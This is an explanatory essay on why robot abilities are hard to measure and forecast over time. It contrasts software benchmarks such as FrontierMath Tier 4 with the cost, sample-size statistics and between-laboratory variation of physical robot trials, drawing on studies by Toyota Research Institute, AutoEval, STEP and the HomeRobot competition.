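# Why robot abilities are hard to compare over time, and what this does to forecasts

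## What a capability trend needs and why software tests supply it

Researchers usually measure progress in artificial intelligence by giving successive systems the same set of tasks and comparing the scores. A benchmark is such a set of tasks together with its scoring rule. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have many benchmarks, and forecasters fit lines to the scores and extend them to estimate what next year's models will do. Robots have far fewer benchmarks. Each robot is tested in a particular room, with a particular arm and lighting, and another laboratory can seldom reproduce the test closely enough to compare scores. People still forecast robot abilities, but how much those forecasts deserve to be trusted depends on the measurements behind them. Those measurements are easiest to judge by comparison with a field where measurement mostly works.

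### A cup and a sink

A robot's policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, write this as a function from observations to actions, π: O → A. The function runs repeatedly while the robot moves, each time on a new image. A generalist policy is meant to do many tasks from spoken or written instructions, so "put the cup in the dishwasher" would need a new instruction but not a new program. The robot body is the machine that the policy controls: the arm, the gripper, the cameras and the brackets that hold them. Policies can't be freely swapped between bodies. One policy may output joint positions and another the pose of the gripper, which alone makes it awkward to give both the same test.

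A trial is one attempt at the task from a fixed starting scene. The cup stands on a mark on the counter, the policy starts, and an observer notes whether the cup is in the sink when time runs out. Before the next trial, somebody has to reset the scene by putting the cup back on its mark with the handle facing the same way as before.

The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. A progress score gives partial credit for completed steps. Suppose a robot has to reach for a cup, lift it, carry it and release it. In ten trials, it completes the task five times, drops the cup after lifting it three times, and gets no further than reaching it twice. The success rate is 50% and the progress score is 70%. Either number fairly describes the ten trials, but a chart that mixes the two measures can't show a reliable trend.

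Fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy on data from a particular task or robot, such as fifty recordings of one arm moving a cup in one kitchen. It may raise the success rate substantially, but the score then reflects both the policy and those recordings. The same instruction can also describe tasks of different difficulty. Yang and colleagues give the example of "retrieve the mug", which is easy if the mug is in front of the robot and much harder if it is in a closed cabinet in a large kitchen, where the robot must work out where mugs are likely to be and open doors to look.

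### What a line needs before anyone extends it

To identify a trend, a forecaster needs a test that has stayed the same for several years and results on it from many systems, preferably built by several developers. Two results are too few because any number of curves pass through two points. If all the results come from one laboratory, a change in how it sets up its test kitchen looks just like a change in the robots' ability.

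The forecaster also needs to know the error on each score. For a success rate p measured over n independent trials, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1−p)/n. Five successes in ten trials means a success rate of 50%, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. If next year's policy succeeds seven times in ten, the 20-point improvement is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 21 points. A thousand trials would reduce the error on each score to about 1.6 points.

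A trend also needs a scale whose steps mean the same at both ends. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 89% to 99% are both gains of ten points, but the second cuts failures from eleven in a hundred to one, which is the larger change for anyone relying on the robot. The test also needs room for scores to rise. Once the best systems all score so high that the test no longer separates them, it is saturated and can't measure further progress.

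### Doubling times and log-odds

The simplest fit is a straight line, score = a + b × (release date), where b is the gain per year. For a quantity that grows by a constant factor, the forecaster fits the line to its logarithm instead:

log₂(quantity) = a + t/D

Imagine a robot that can work without help for 1 minute in January, 2 minutes in May, 4 in September and 8 the following January. Its doubling time is four months, and extending this trend gives 64 minutes a year later. The best-known doubling times in AI are for a similar quantity, the time horizons measured by the evaluation organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes with a given probability.

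A success rate cannot keep doubling, since it stops at 100%. The usual remedy is to convert it to log-odds, which have no upper limit. The log-odds of a success rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 12% has log-odds of about −2, 27% has −1, 50% has 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. The steps from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are the same size on this scale, because each multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. But the conversion doesn't change the tasks. If half of a test is easy and the other half is very hard, systems will climb quickly to 50% and then stay there, whichever scale is used.

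### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, and its hardest part, Tier 4, shows how much of the above a software test provides with little extra effort. Tier 4 opened on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems and a top score of about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The 5% is a little low, since *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gave 6.3% for the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* recorded 6.25% on the day of the announcement, which is exactly 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 97.6% from September 2026, which fits 40 of the 41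 private problems in the current version.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains how the test works. Each problem is a piece of text. The model may reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), and must submit a Python function that returns the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0. Nothing has to be reset between attempts, and every copy of a problem is identical, so a thousand copies can run side by side.

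Software tests are easy to repeat. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in the benchmark's easier tiers 32 times, making 9,280 attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% at least once across the 32 runs. At two minutes per trial, including the reset, a robot arm would need nearly eight 40-hour weeks to make as many attempts.

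Software tests also make it easy to state the margin of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19%, plus or minus 6 points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post on a round of high-compute runs, reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in each of two runs, solving six problems each time and eight different problems in total. Epoch can also look for signs of leaked answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% overall, with 25% on the problems OpenAI had and 55% on those it had never received. The gap is not statistically significant, and it runs the opposite way from what memorised answers would produce.

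In order of score, with log-odds added:

| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | original | 6.25% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | original | 13% | −1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 19% | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | original | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | revised | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | revised | 87.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | revised | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The middle column matters because Tier 4 did not stay the same. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of its 50 problems and removed 7 more. The 38% score came before that revision and the 83% score came after it, so some of the increase may come from repaired problems. Epoch had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025. Software tests do make it possible to correct past scores. When Epoch found two faulty problems in January 2026, it re-graded the answers that models had already given to one of them.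 For the other, it re-ran every model that had scored above 10%. It could do this because the old answers were on file and the old models still worked.

The three fits give very different results on these figures. A straight line from 6.25% to 97.6% over fourteen months rises by 6.5 points a month and passes 100% within a month of its last point. A doubling-time fit has the score doubling almost exactly four times, once every three and a half months, and puts the next doubling at 195%. (Counting from o4-mini's release in April 2025, as a fit against release dates should, lengthens the doubling time to a little over four months.) Log-odds give a sensible-looking line that rises about 0.46 units a month and predicts roughly 99.8% half a year later, but a test with 41 problems cannot check that prediction, since a single miss lowers the score by 2.4 points. The error in log-odds also grows near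 the top, where moving from 39 to 40 correct answers adds 0.72, compared with 0.10 for moving from 20 to 21.

Epoch has since declared Tier 4 saturated, and each of its problems has now been solved by at least one model. The tier offered results for many systems, known errors and a record that could be corrected, but it could track improvement for only fourteen months. Scores on its successors start low again. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 problems in a newer set built from the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Forecasters can extend the trend by running older models on the newer test, as long as those models remain available.

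### Four conditions that robots weaken

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, November 2026), a position paper, lists four conditions that software meets: an interface native to the model, outcomes that a program can verify, abundant data, and environments that are easy to copy and reset. It argues that all four are weaker for physical robots. The paper uses these conditions to explain why digital agents became so capable, and its grades for different fields are the authors' judgement rather than measurements. The same conditions explain about equally well why the abilities of digital agents are easy to measure.

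With a native interface, the model receives the state of the world as text and acts by writing text or code. A robot gets only a partial view through noisy sensors, and no camera shows how heavy a cup is or how hard the gripper is squeezing it. Its commands take effect with a delay, and their meaning depends on controllers, reference frames and units. Even a modest step away from text seems to hurt performance. The paper cites earlier work in which agents that operate a computer through pixels and clicks had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than agents in software and reasoning. A robot's score reflects both its interface and its policy, which makes it hard to measure the policy alone.

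The physical interface also rules out the cheapest conceivable robot test, a file of recorded camera images, each paired with the correct movement. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, explains that small errors in movement accumulate and lead to different outcomes, and that a good policy compensates for them. If an arm drifts two centimetres to the left, its camera soon captures scenes that are not in the recording, so the file cannot show whether the arm would have recovered.

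A coding agent's outcomes are verifiable because compilers and automated tests show whether its work runs. In the paper's robot example, by contrast, a grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. Automatic judges that work from images don't solve this yet, because they tend to score ambiguous evidence as success. Human observers therefore have to judge the results, and they must agree on whether a cup balanced on the rim counts as in the sink. To measure a trend over several years, they also have to keep that standard constant, since a more lenient judge raises scores just as a better robot does. Software checks can also be wrong, as the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 show, but Epoch could fix the fault for past systems, whereas a robot trial from 2023 can be re-graded only if someone filmed it well.

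Coding models have far more training data than robot models. OpenAI trained its early coding model Codex on code from 54 million public repositories. DROID, a well-known robot dataset, holds 76,000 recorded movements, about 350 hours in all. Collecting it took 50 people on three continents twelve months, which comes to about seven hours of recorded motion per person. Most such data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot at a distance, so it accumulates no faster than people can work. Scarce data affects measurement less directly than the other conditions do, probably mainly through fine-tuning. A policy trained on data from few kitchens often needs recordings from the test kitchen before it works there at all, and then no two laboratories are testing quite the same policy.

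Software tests run in sandboxes that a developer can copy, run in parallel, reset and replay. Simulation gives robot developers some of these advantages. A four-legged robot learned to walk over uneven ground in about twenty minutes, with thousands of simulated robots training in parallel. Simulators handle rigid bodies well, but they are much less good at cloth, liquids and many kinds of contact. The difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot is called the sim-to-real gap. On a physical robot, each reset takes time and often requires a person.

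Resetting the scene does not reset the robot either. Motors heat up over hours of work and voltage sags under load, so the same command produces a weaker or later movement at the end of the day than at the start. *It Can Think* claims that hardware often affects the result more than the algorithm does. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an experiment on simulated tabletop tasks in which researchers changed only hardware and setup, such as camera mounting, calibration, control rate and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the pooled success rate of eight policies fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

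## Toyota Research Institute's trials and the cost of testing real robots

Toyota Research Institute, a research arm of the carmaker, ran about 1,800 trials on physical robots to find out whether a policy learns a task better after training on hundreds of other tasks. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025) reports these trials and another 47,000 in simulation. The researchers took more precautions than is usual in robotics papers, but still could not settle many of the task-by-task comparisons.

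### Three policies and eight tasks

A large behavior model is a policy trained on recordings of many different tasks. The institute trained its version on about 1,700 hours of recordings. It collected 545 of those hours itself, covering 532 tasks, and took the rest from public datasets. The model starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a plan for the next 1.6 seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first half of the plan, then the model makes a new plan from new images.

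The team compared three policies with the same network design: a single-task policy trained only on recordings of one task, a pretrained policy trained on the whole collection, and a fine-tuned policy trained on the whole collection and then on the same recordings of that one task. Any lead the fine-tuned policy has over the single-task policy should come from the earlier training.

Each robot had two arms fixed to a table and up to six cameras. Three of the eight physical tasks were short and already appeared in the pretraining data: putting a kiwi in the centre of the table, turning a mug the right way up and pushing a coaster to a mug. The other five were long and new to the model: clearing a kitchen counter, fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel, coring and slicing an apple, cleaning a litter box and setting a breakfast tray. The team also tested the short tasks under changed conditions,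 using either a robot that had supplied no fine-tuning data for the task or unfamiliar objects and clutter.

The team ran 50 trials for every combination of task, policy and condition. The short tasks had eight combinations of task and condition, so testing three policies on them took 1,200 trials. The long tasks took another 500. The team left the pretrained policy out of these because it did not expect that policy to succeed. Testing two extra versions of the breakfast policy, fine-tuned on less data, brought the total to 1,800.

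The operators ran the trials in bundles. For each bundle they set up one starting scene and let every policy attempt it once, in random order, restoring the scene between attempts. Changes in the light during the day therefore affected all the policies about equally. The operators did not know which policy was running, so their expectations could not favour one of them. To restore a scene, the operator looked at the live camera image laid over a picture of the target scene and moved the objects until the two matched.

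For the long tasks, the operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each step. The apple task had fourteen questions, from grasping the apple to putting the knife back in its crock. The progress score was the share of steps completed. Other people then re-scored about 27% of the trials and disagreed with 2.3% of the success verdicts and 6.25% of the answers about steps.

### What the trials showed

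With all tasks pooled, the fine-tuned policy beat the single-task policy both on physical robots and in simulation. Results on individual tasks were less clear. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy had a statistically significant lead on two of the three short physical tasks. It led significantly on two of the five long tasks by success rate and on four by progress score. In simulation, with about 200 trials per combination, it led on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed conditions.

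The saving in training data was easier to see. A policy fine-tuned on only 15% of the breakfast recordings had a higher progress score than the single-task policy, which never set the whole breakfast tray. The team estimates that pretraining cuts the task-specific data a policy needs by a factor of three to five. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained policy did no better than the single-task policy in any of the eight physical combinations, and significantly worse in three.

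Epoch AI wrote in a 2026 survey of robot abilities that the pretrained model, once fine-tuned, matched or outperformed specialists on nearly all tasks in these trials. That is accurate, but "matched" means only that no difference was found between the two policies, which does not show that they are equally good.

Two of the short tasks show how much a success rate depends on the testing rules. On physical robots, operators ended a trial only when the robot had succeeded, behaved dangerously or stopped making progress. The simulator cut every trial off at a fixed time. Barreiros and colleagues re-scored the physical trials as if the simulator's time limit had applied to them:

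| Task | Policy | Operator decides when to stop | Simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi | single-task | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi | pretrained | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi | fine-tuned | 82% | 70% |
| Mug | single-task | 84% | 46% |
| Mug | pretrained | 56% | 28% |
| Mug | fine-tuned | 88% | 50% |

On the mug task, the fine-tuned policy scores 4 points higher than the single-task policy under either stopping rule, but the time limit lowers both scores by 38 points. If one year's paper reported 50% and the next year's reported 88%, readers would see rapid progress even though only the stopping rule had changed.

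The team puts little weight on the absolute success rates. It aimed for tasks hard enough to produce rates near 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see, and it could have lowered the rates by varying the starting positions more. The study is good evidence about training methods in 2025, but even Toyota would find it difficult to repeat the tests years later and start a trend line from these percentages, because its robots change too. While collecting the data, the institute replaced the grippers, fingers and wrist cameras on its robots and retired the older version. In April 2026 the team released the outcome of every trial in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models* (2026), which lets others redo the statistics but not repeat the trials.

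After the trials, the team discovered that its code had scaled some of the pretraining data with the wrong constants. Repeating the physical trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model only in simulation. The correction made little difference there under normal conditions but improved performance under changed ones.

### What one physical trial costs

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that testing OpenVLA, an open generalist policy, against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials on four robot setups and more than 100 hours of human labour, or roughly 2.4 minutes per trial. A well-organised test can be faster, and *RoboDojo* (2026) reports 180 trials in 202 minutes, including resets. Long tasks take more time to test. Toyota's robot may need three minutes for the apple alone, and someone must then wipe the table and fetch another apple before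 the next trial.

These papers report hours but no prices. If an operator's time costs $40 an hour (an assumed figure), the labour costs about $1.60 for one OpenVLA trial and about $4,000 for all 2,500. *It Can Think* calls real-world evaluation "slow and horribly expensive to run", although $1.60 per trial is low. The number of trials probably explains most of this difference, but the wage calculation also omits a good deal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, would add tool changes, human takeovers and maintenance, and would include failed attempts in the cost of each success.

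The WidowX arm that Zhou and colleagues use costs less than $3,500, but its cheap motors overheat. When they tested one policy 450 times over about 11 hours, its success rate began to drop after roughly eight hours. They now let the motors cool for 20 minutes every six hours. In many trials of a task at a toy sink, hard contact with the scene also made motors fail, and they had to restart those trials. Toyota's larger robots need weekly calibration.

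The operator can do little else while a trial runs, because somebody has to watch for dangerous movements and decide when the robot is stuck. The operator then has to reset the scene. Toyota's operators found this hardest when the scene contained many objects, cloth, or messy materials such as food and liquids, or when the task involved irreversible actions. Matching each scene to its picture made the trials more comparable but slower, and operators still sometimes misplaced an object, forgot one, or chose a similar but wrong one.

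Failed attempts add to the work of testing, so a clumsy policy may well take more time and human help to test than a good one. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) recorded the time, joint travel and human help used in each attempt as a home-built arm practised placing a cube and retrieving it. Failed attempts took up 36% of the execution time under one practice schedule and 27% under the other, a difference that was not statistically significant in 51 minutes of data. One schedule needed more human time than the other, mostly because the arm had knocked cubes out of reach.

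Running a larger test does little to reduce the operator time needed per trial. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), operator time for six policies grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks and trials. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes cheap robot arms that work side by side, but people still reset the scenes and do much of the scoring, which limits how many arms one operator can supervise.

### How many trials a comparison needs

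If a robot succeeds in five of ten trials, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 24% to 76% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. With 25 successes in 50 trials, the interval is 37% to 63%. Barreiros and colleagues similarly report on their project page that 50 trials generally leave an interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide.

To compare two policies with true success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed for each is approximately

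n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials per policy. At three minutes per trial that is about 19 hours for each policy and 38.5 hours for the pair, on a single task. The gap enters the formula squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the work:

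| True success rates | Trials per policy | Hours for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 3.6 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 | 9.1 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 38.5 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | 156 |

Robot papers usually report 10 to 60 trials per test setting, according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). With 50 trials per policy, a real improvement in success rate from 50% to 60% would be statistically significant only about one time in six. The better policy would need a true success rate of about 76% for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. These figures support the Toyota team's warning that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

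Toyota's 50 trials per combination fall within the usual range. Much of the study's strength comes from pooling five long tasks, which gives 250 trials per policy. But the pooled result is an average over those five tasks, and a laboratory that chose five others might get a different result.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Training the same network twice on the same data produces two policies that differ somewhat in skill. The Toyota team tested particular trained policies and did not measure this variation. Measuring it with statistical significance would have been very expensive.

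Plotting a trend line from five policies, one from each of five years, would take 38,500 trials if each policy were tested 385 times on each of 20 tasks. At three minutes per trial, that is about 1,900 hours, nearly a full working year for one operator. This assumes that all five policies still run on the same robot.

### Stopping early

Researchers can save trials by stopping once one policy is clearly ahead, but they need a test designed for repeated checks. If they use an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, check the result after every trial and stop as soon as it is significant, the total risk of a false alarm rises above 5%, because each check adds another chance of one. Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP that keeps the total risk within the chosen limit despite these checks.

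Before the first trial, the evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of a false alarm and the largest number of trials they can run, say 5% and 100 trials per policy. STEP spreads the risk evenly over the 100 rounds, so the total risk allowed rises by 0.05 percentage points each round. In each round, both policies make one attempt. The evaluator then looks up the running tally, perhaps nine successes against three, in a set of rules computed beforehand. Depending on the tally, the evaluator declares the new policy better, declares the old one better, or continues. To create the rules, a computer calculates how often two equally good policies would produce each tally. It then makes as many tallies as possible stopping points without exceeding the risk allowed up to that round. If the trials run out first, the test ends without a verdict.

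STEP saved many trials when the policies differed a lot. Over 50 trials each, an early version of a towel-folding policy succeeded 56% of the time and a later version 92%. STEP needed only the first 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials the evaluator had set. Another policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP needed only 8 to 13 trials under each condition.

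When two policies were closely matched, neither STEP nor the two older sequential tests could show which was better. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76% of 100 trials, and Octo, another open generalist policy, did so in 68%. Snyder and colleagues calculate that detecting a gap of this size would take a budget of about 500 trials per policy, and the fixed-size formula above gives almost the same number, 491.

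STEP handles only success and failure, so it cannot use progress scores. It also assumes that conditions stay the same from trial to trial, which overheating motors can violate. A test that stops after eight trials can identify the better policy but leave its success rate very uncertain. The gap measured when a test stops early also tends to be too large, because lucky streaks end tests soonest. Forecasters need the success rates themselves to draw a trend line, so evaluators have to keep testing after they know which policy is better. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) handles a limited number of trials differently, with a method that chooses which camera positions, table heights and object positions to try within 100 trials.

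### Automatic resets and scoring

Zhou and colleagues reduce the human work in each trial by automating the operator's two main jobs, judging success and resetting the scene. To set up a task in their system, AutoEval, a person spends less than ten minutes collecting about 1,000 images of success and failure. These are used to fine-tune a model that answers a question such as whether the drawer is open. The person then records about 100 demonstrations of putting the scene back in order, which are used to train an existing generalist policy to do the resets. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

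During a test, the policy attempts the task, the first model scores the final image, and the reset policy restores the scene. A second model checks the scene and triggers another reset if the first one failed. The software also keeps the arm inside a safe area and restarts motors that have cut out. If repeated resets fail, perhaps because an object has fallen off the table, the software messages a person on call.

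In one 24-hour run, a single arm made about 850 trials on drawer tasks and needed help three times. Zhou and colleagues put the human time at about three minutes, compared with about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. At that pace, one arm could make the 770 trials needed to tell a 50% success rate from a 60% one in less than a day.

To check the scores, they ran six policies on five tasks both automatically and with human operators, with 50 trials per policy and task each way. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. That is good enough to rank policies, but it does not guarantee that the percentages agree. In a close look at 50 trials of putting a toy eggplant in a sink, three went wrong because the model recorded a false success and the reset then failed. More trials do not reduce this kind of error. If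 it favours one policy over another, the measured gap between them will be wrong even if 385 trials of each make it precise.

AutoEval also gave consistent results over two months, which matters more for tracking trends than its speed does. A station that stays the same for years could test each new policy alongside the old ones, but it would cover very little. AutoEval's five tasks involve a drawer, a toy eggplant and a cloth on a tabletop, and each new task needs its own scoring model and usually its own reset policy. The system gives no progress scores and cannot vary the lighting or camera angle in a controlled way. Zhou and colleagues expect room-scale resets for mobile robots to be harder. Simulation avoids physical resets but introduces the sim-to-real gap.

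*From Rollout to Reset* (2026) extends automatic resets to longer tasks. Its system, HALTER, estimates the state of the scene after a trial and plans a reset from there, so it can handle a policy that fails halfway through. That could help with a half-set breakfast tray, but Toyota's apple task would still need a new apple for every trial in which the robot started cutting.

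## HomeRobot, ManipulationNet and the problem of differing laboratories

Toyota's trials can be compared with one another because one team ran them all on the same robots and under the same rules. Measuring a trend over several years usually requires combining results from different laboratories, where much more than the policy differs.

### What differs between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories report success rates of 50% and 70% for putting a cup in a sink. The second may have the better policy, but its higher rate may also come from a stronger arm, a gripper with softer fingers, a camera that looks down on the cup, steadier light, a cup with a larger handle, or an operator who tends to set the cup down within easy reach. *CLIFT* (2026), a report on training humanoid robots, adds hardware wear to the list and warns that such small differences can change a task's difficulty considerably.

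Laboratories may also define success differently. *RB2* (Dasari, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts a lunchbox as unzipped once the robot has opened half of the zip. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) counts a drawer as opened even if the arm never returns to its starting position. A stricter laboratory could count both results as failures.

Dasari and colleagues ran the same experiments in two laboratories that both used Franka Panda arms. The cameras differed, and one arm stood on a pedestal while the other was fixed to a custom-built table. The policies also differed slightly, because the vision part of each one learned from images of its own laboratory. In the pouring task, the robot tipped 50 grams of almonds from one cup into another, and its score was the share that landed in the second cup. Moving this experiment to the other laboratory changed the scores by 20%, but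 we can't tell from that figure which difference mattered most.

Yakefu and colleagues varied only who set up the scene. They run RoboChallenge, a service that lets outside teams control its robots over the internet. For two tasks, they had three kinds of people test the same policy. Experienced testers had recorded the training demonstrations and tried to place the objects the same way. New testers had only read the instructions. The third group were the policy's developers, who wanted a good result.

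The developers got higher success rates than the other testers. They noticed where the policy tended to succeed and kept putting the objects there, though the placement still looked random. The new testers' results were the least stable, partly because they did not know how far to vary the positions. Yakefu and colleagues now have testers match each scene to a picture, as Toyota's operators did, and find that this gives more stable results than relying on experienced testers.

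Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UMI-Bench 1.0*, measured how much the objects and their positions affect a policy's score. They tested three policies on ten tabletop tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task. The average progress score was 59.6 out of 100 when the training data covered both the objects and the positions. It fell to 53.5 with unfamiliar objects, 45.3 with unfamiliar positions or motion, and 40.2 with both. So two laboratories that differ only in how they lay out the table could report scores 14 points apart for the same policy.

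Tight control of the setup makes these differences much smaller. *RoboDojo* reports that over three rounds of tests on one standard setup, each policy's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. For *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), researchers built a copy of their test station at another location, with an identical light box, cameras and low-cost arm. They matched the camera angles, converted the policies' commands to suit the new arm, and found comparable success rates at both stations. But they compared only the eight tasks with the highest success rates, where small differences between stations probably matter less.

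Even a single laboratory can fail to keep its setup constant. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, the front camera on one station was misaligned for every policy except one, and this may have lowered the other policies' scores.

### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Robotics papers use "reproduce" and "replicate" loosely. Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, define each word by whether the laboratory, the robot system and the conditions stay the same. The conditions are the data supplied to the robot, the objects, the task and the surroundings.

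| Experiment | Laboratory | Conditions | Robot system | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | same | same | same | chance variation |
| Iterated | same | changed | same | whether the ability carries over to new conditions |
| Iterated | same | same | changed | which of two systems is better |
| Reproduced | different | same | same | whether the result holds elsewhere |
| Replicated | different | same | changed | how systems in different laboratories compare |

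Toyota's 50 trials per combination are repeated experiments in this sense, and the second VLA-REPLICA station provides a reproduced one. A forecaster who compares a 2023 policy from one laboratory with a 2026 policy from another has at best a replicated experiment, and can't separate the effect of the change in policy from that of the change in laboratory.

Norton and Flynn recommend, following Dasari and colleagues, that a laboratory with a new policy also test the old one on its own robot and compare the two. Dasari and colleagues argue that such local rankings vary less between laboratories than raw scores do. In their tests, the simplest of five learning methods, which plans a whole movement from one image, came first or joint first on all four tasks in both laboratories. The rankings of the other methods were less consistent. On the unzipping task, one laboratory gave the top four methods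 four different ranks, while the other could not distinguish between them.

Retesting an old policy roughly doubles the work, and it requires that someone has kept the policy in a form that runs on the new robot. If the improvement comes from a new gripper rather than new software, the laboratory also has to buy or build the old gripper. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one policy performs than another, and that difference can still vary between laboratories.

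### HomeRobot

Another way to remove differences between laboratories is to test everyone's policy in one place. The 2023 HomeRobot competition did this for open-vocabulary pick and place, in which a robot must find an object in an unfamiliar home and move it to a named piece of furniture. "Open-vocabulary" means the instruction can name any object, including kinds the robot has never encountered. *HomeRobot* (2023), the paper that introduced the test, presented it as the first reproducible real-world benchmark for robots that both move around and handle objects.

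*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. Teams submitted their programs in containers, packages that include all the software a program needs, so the organisers could run the same code in simulation and on a robot. Sixty-one teams took part in the simulated stage between July and October 2023. The final simulated test had 250 trials with objects and homes that the teams had not seen. The three best teams then had three trials each in a real apartment, where a robot had to move a plastic cup, a toy animal and a toy lemon.

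| System | Success in simulation | Success in the apartment |
|---|---|---|
| UniTeam | 10.8% | 1 of 3 |
| Rulai | 3.2% | 0 of 3 |
| KuzHum | 2.4% | 0 of 3 |
| Organisers' hand-written baseline | 0.8% | 1 of 3 |
| Organisers' baseline trained by trial and error | 0.0% | 2 of 3 |

UniTeam won without training anything for the competition. It combined an existing object detector with hand-written rules for exploring, navigating, picking up and placing. Many of its improvements dealt with errors. The program required more certainty before accepting something as the target furniture, ignored detections of tables at floor height, and checked whether each step had worked. If the robot failed to pick up an object, it turned left and right to look again or went back to searching. The organisers' baselines ran through the steps once without retrying.

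Recognising objects was a large part of the difficulty. In simulation, the baselines had scored at most 11.6% when the simulator identified every object for them, but only 0.8% when they had to use an object detector, according to the third-placed team's *HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report (Team KuzHum)* (2024).

The simulated results are a reasonable measurement. UniTeam succeeded in 27 of 250 trials and the better baseline in 2, a difference far too large to be chance. The apartment results are weak evidence. Yenamandra and colleagues write that simulation predicted them, since UniTeam had a success, but the baseline that failed every simulated trial did best in the apartment. That reversal may be luck. By Wilson's method, two successes in three trials give a 95% interval of 21% to 94% for the success rate, and no successes in three give 0% to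 56%.

The testing rules also changed. Under the written rules, a robot failed as soon as it hit the furniture. The robots bumped into things often enough that the organisers instead stopped a trial only at the third collision. Another laboratory that followed the written rules would have recorded lower scores.

More trials would have taken a lot of time. The organisers spent about ten hours on real-world testing, or 40 minutes per trial if that covered all 15 trials in the table. They also had only one apartment, and recommended that future competitions test at several sites. RoboArena has since adopted this approach, with volunteers comparing policies in their own laboratories.

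Chris Paxton, who ran the competition while at Meta, calls it a "middling success" in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. He says that the task was too hard for the learning-based methods of the time, and that the organisers spent much of their effort fixing simulator bugs and getting their training environments to work. He also thinks the robot, Hello Robot's $25,000 Stretch, was probably too expensive. None of the teams that answered the organisers' survey, including all three finalists, had one. Today Paxton would choose a robot at less than a tenth of the price and write rules for "home testing", so that people could scatter objects around their own laboratories and get a good idea of how they would do.

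### Sending everyone the same objects

Home testing works better if everyone uses the same objects. In 2015 researchers from Yale, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley released the YCB object set, a kit of everyday objects with matching digital models. Other researchers have since written test procedures for it, from picking objects out of clutter to handling them with two arms. YCB removes one source of variation, but Dasari and colleagues object that it leaves all the others, and that even a different control rate can favour some methods.

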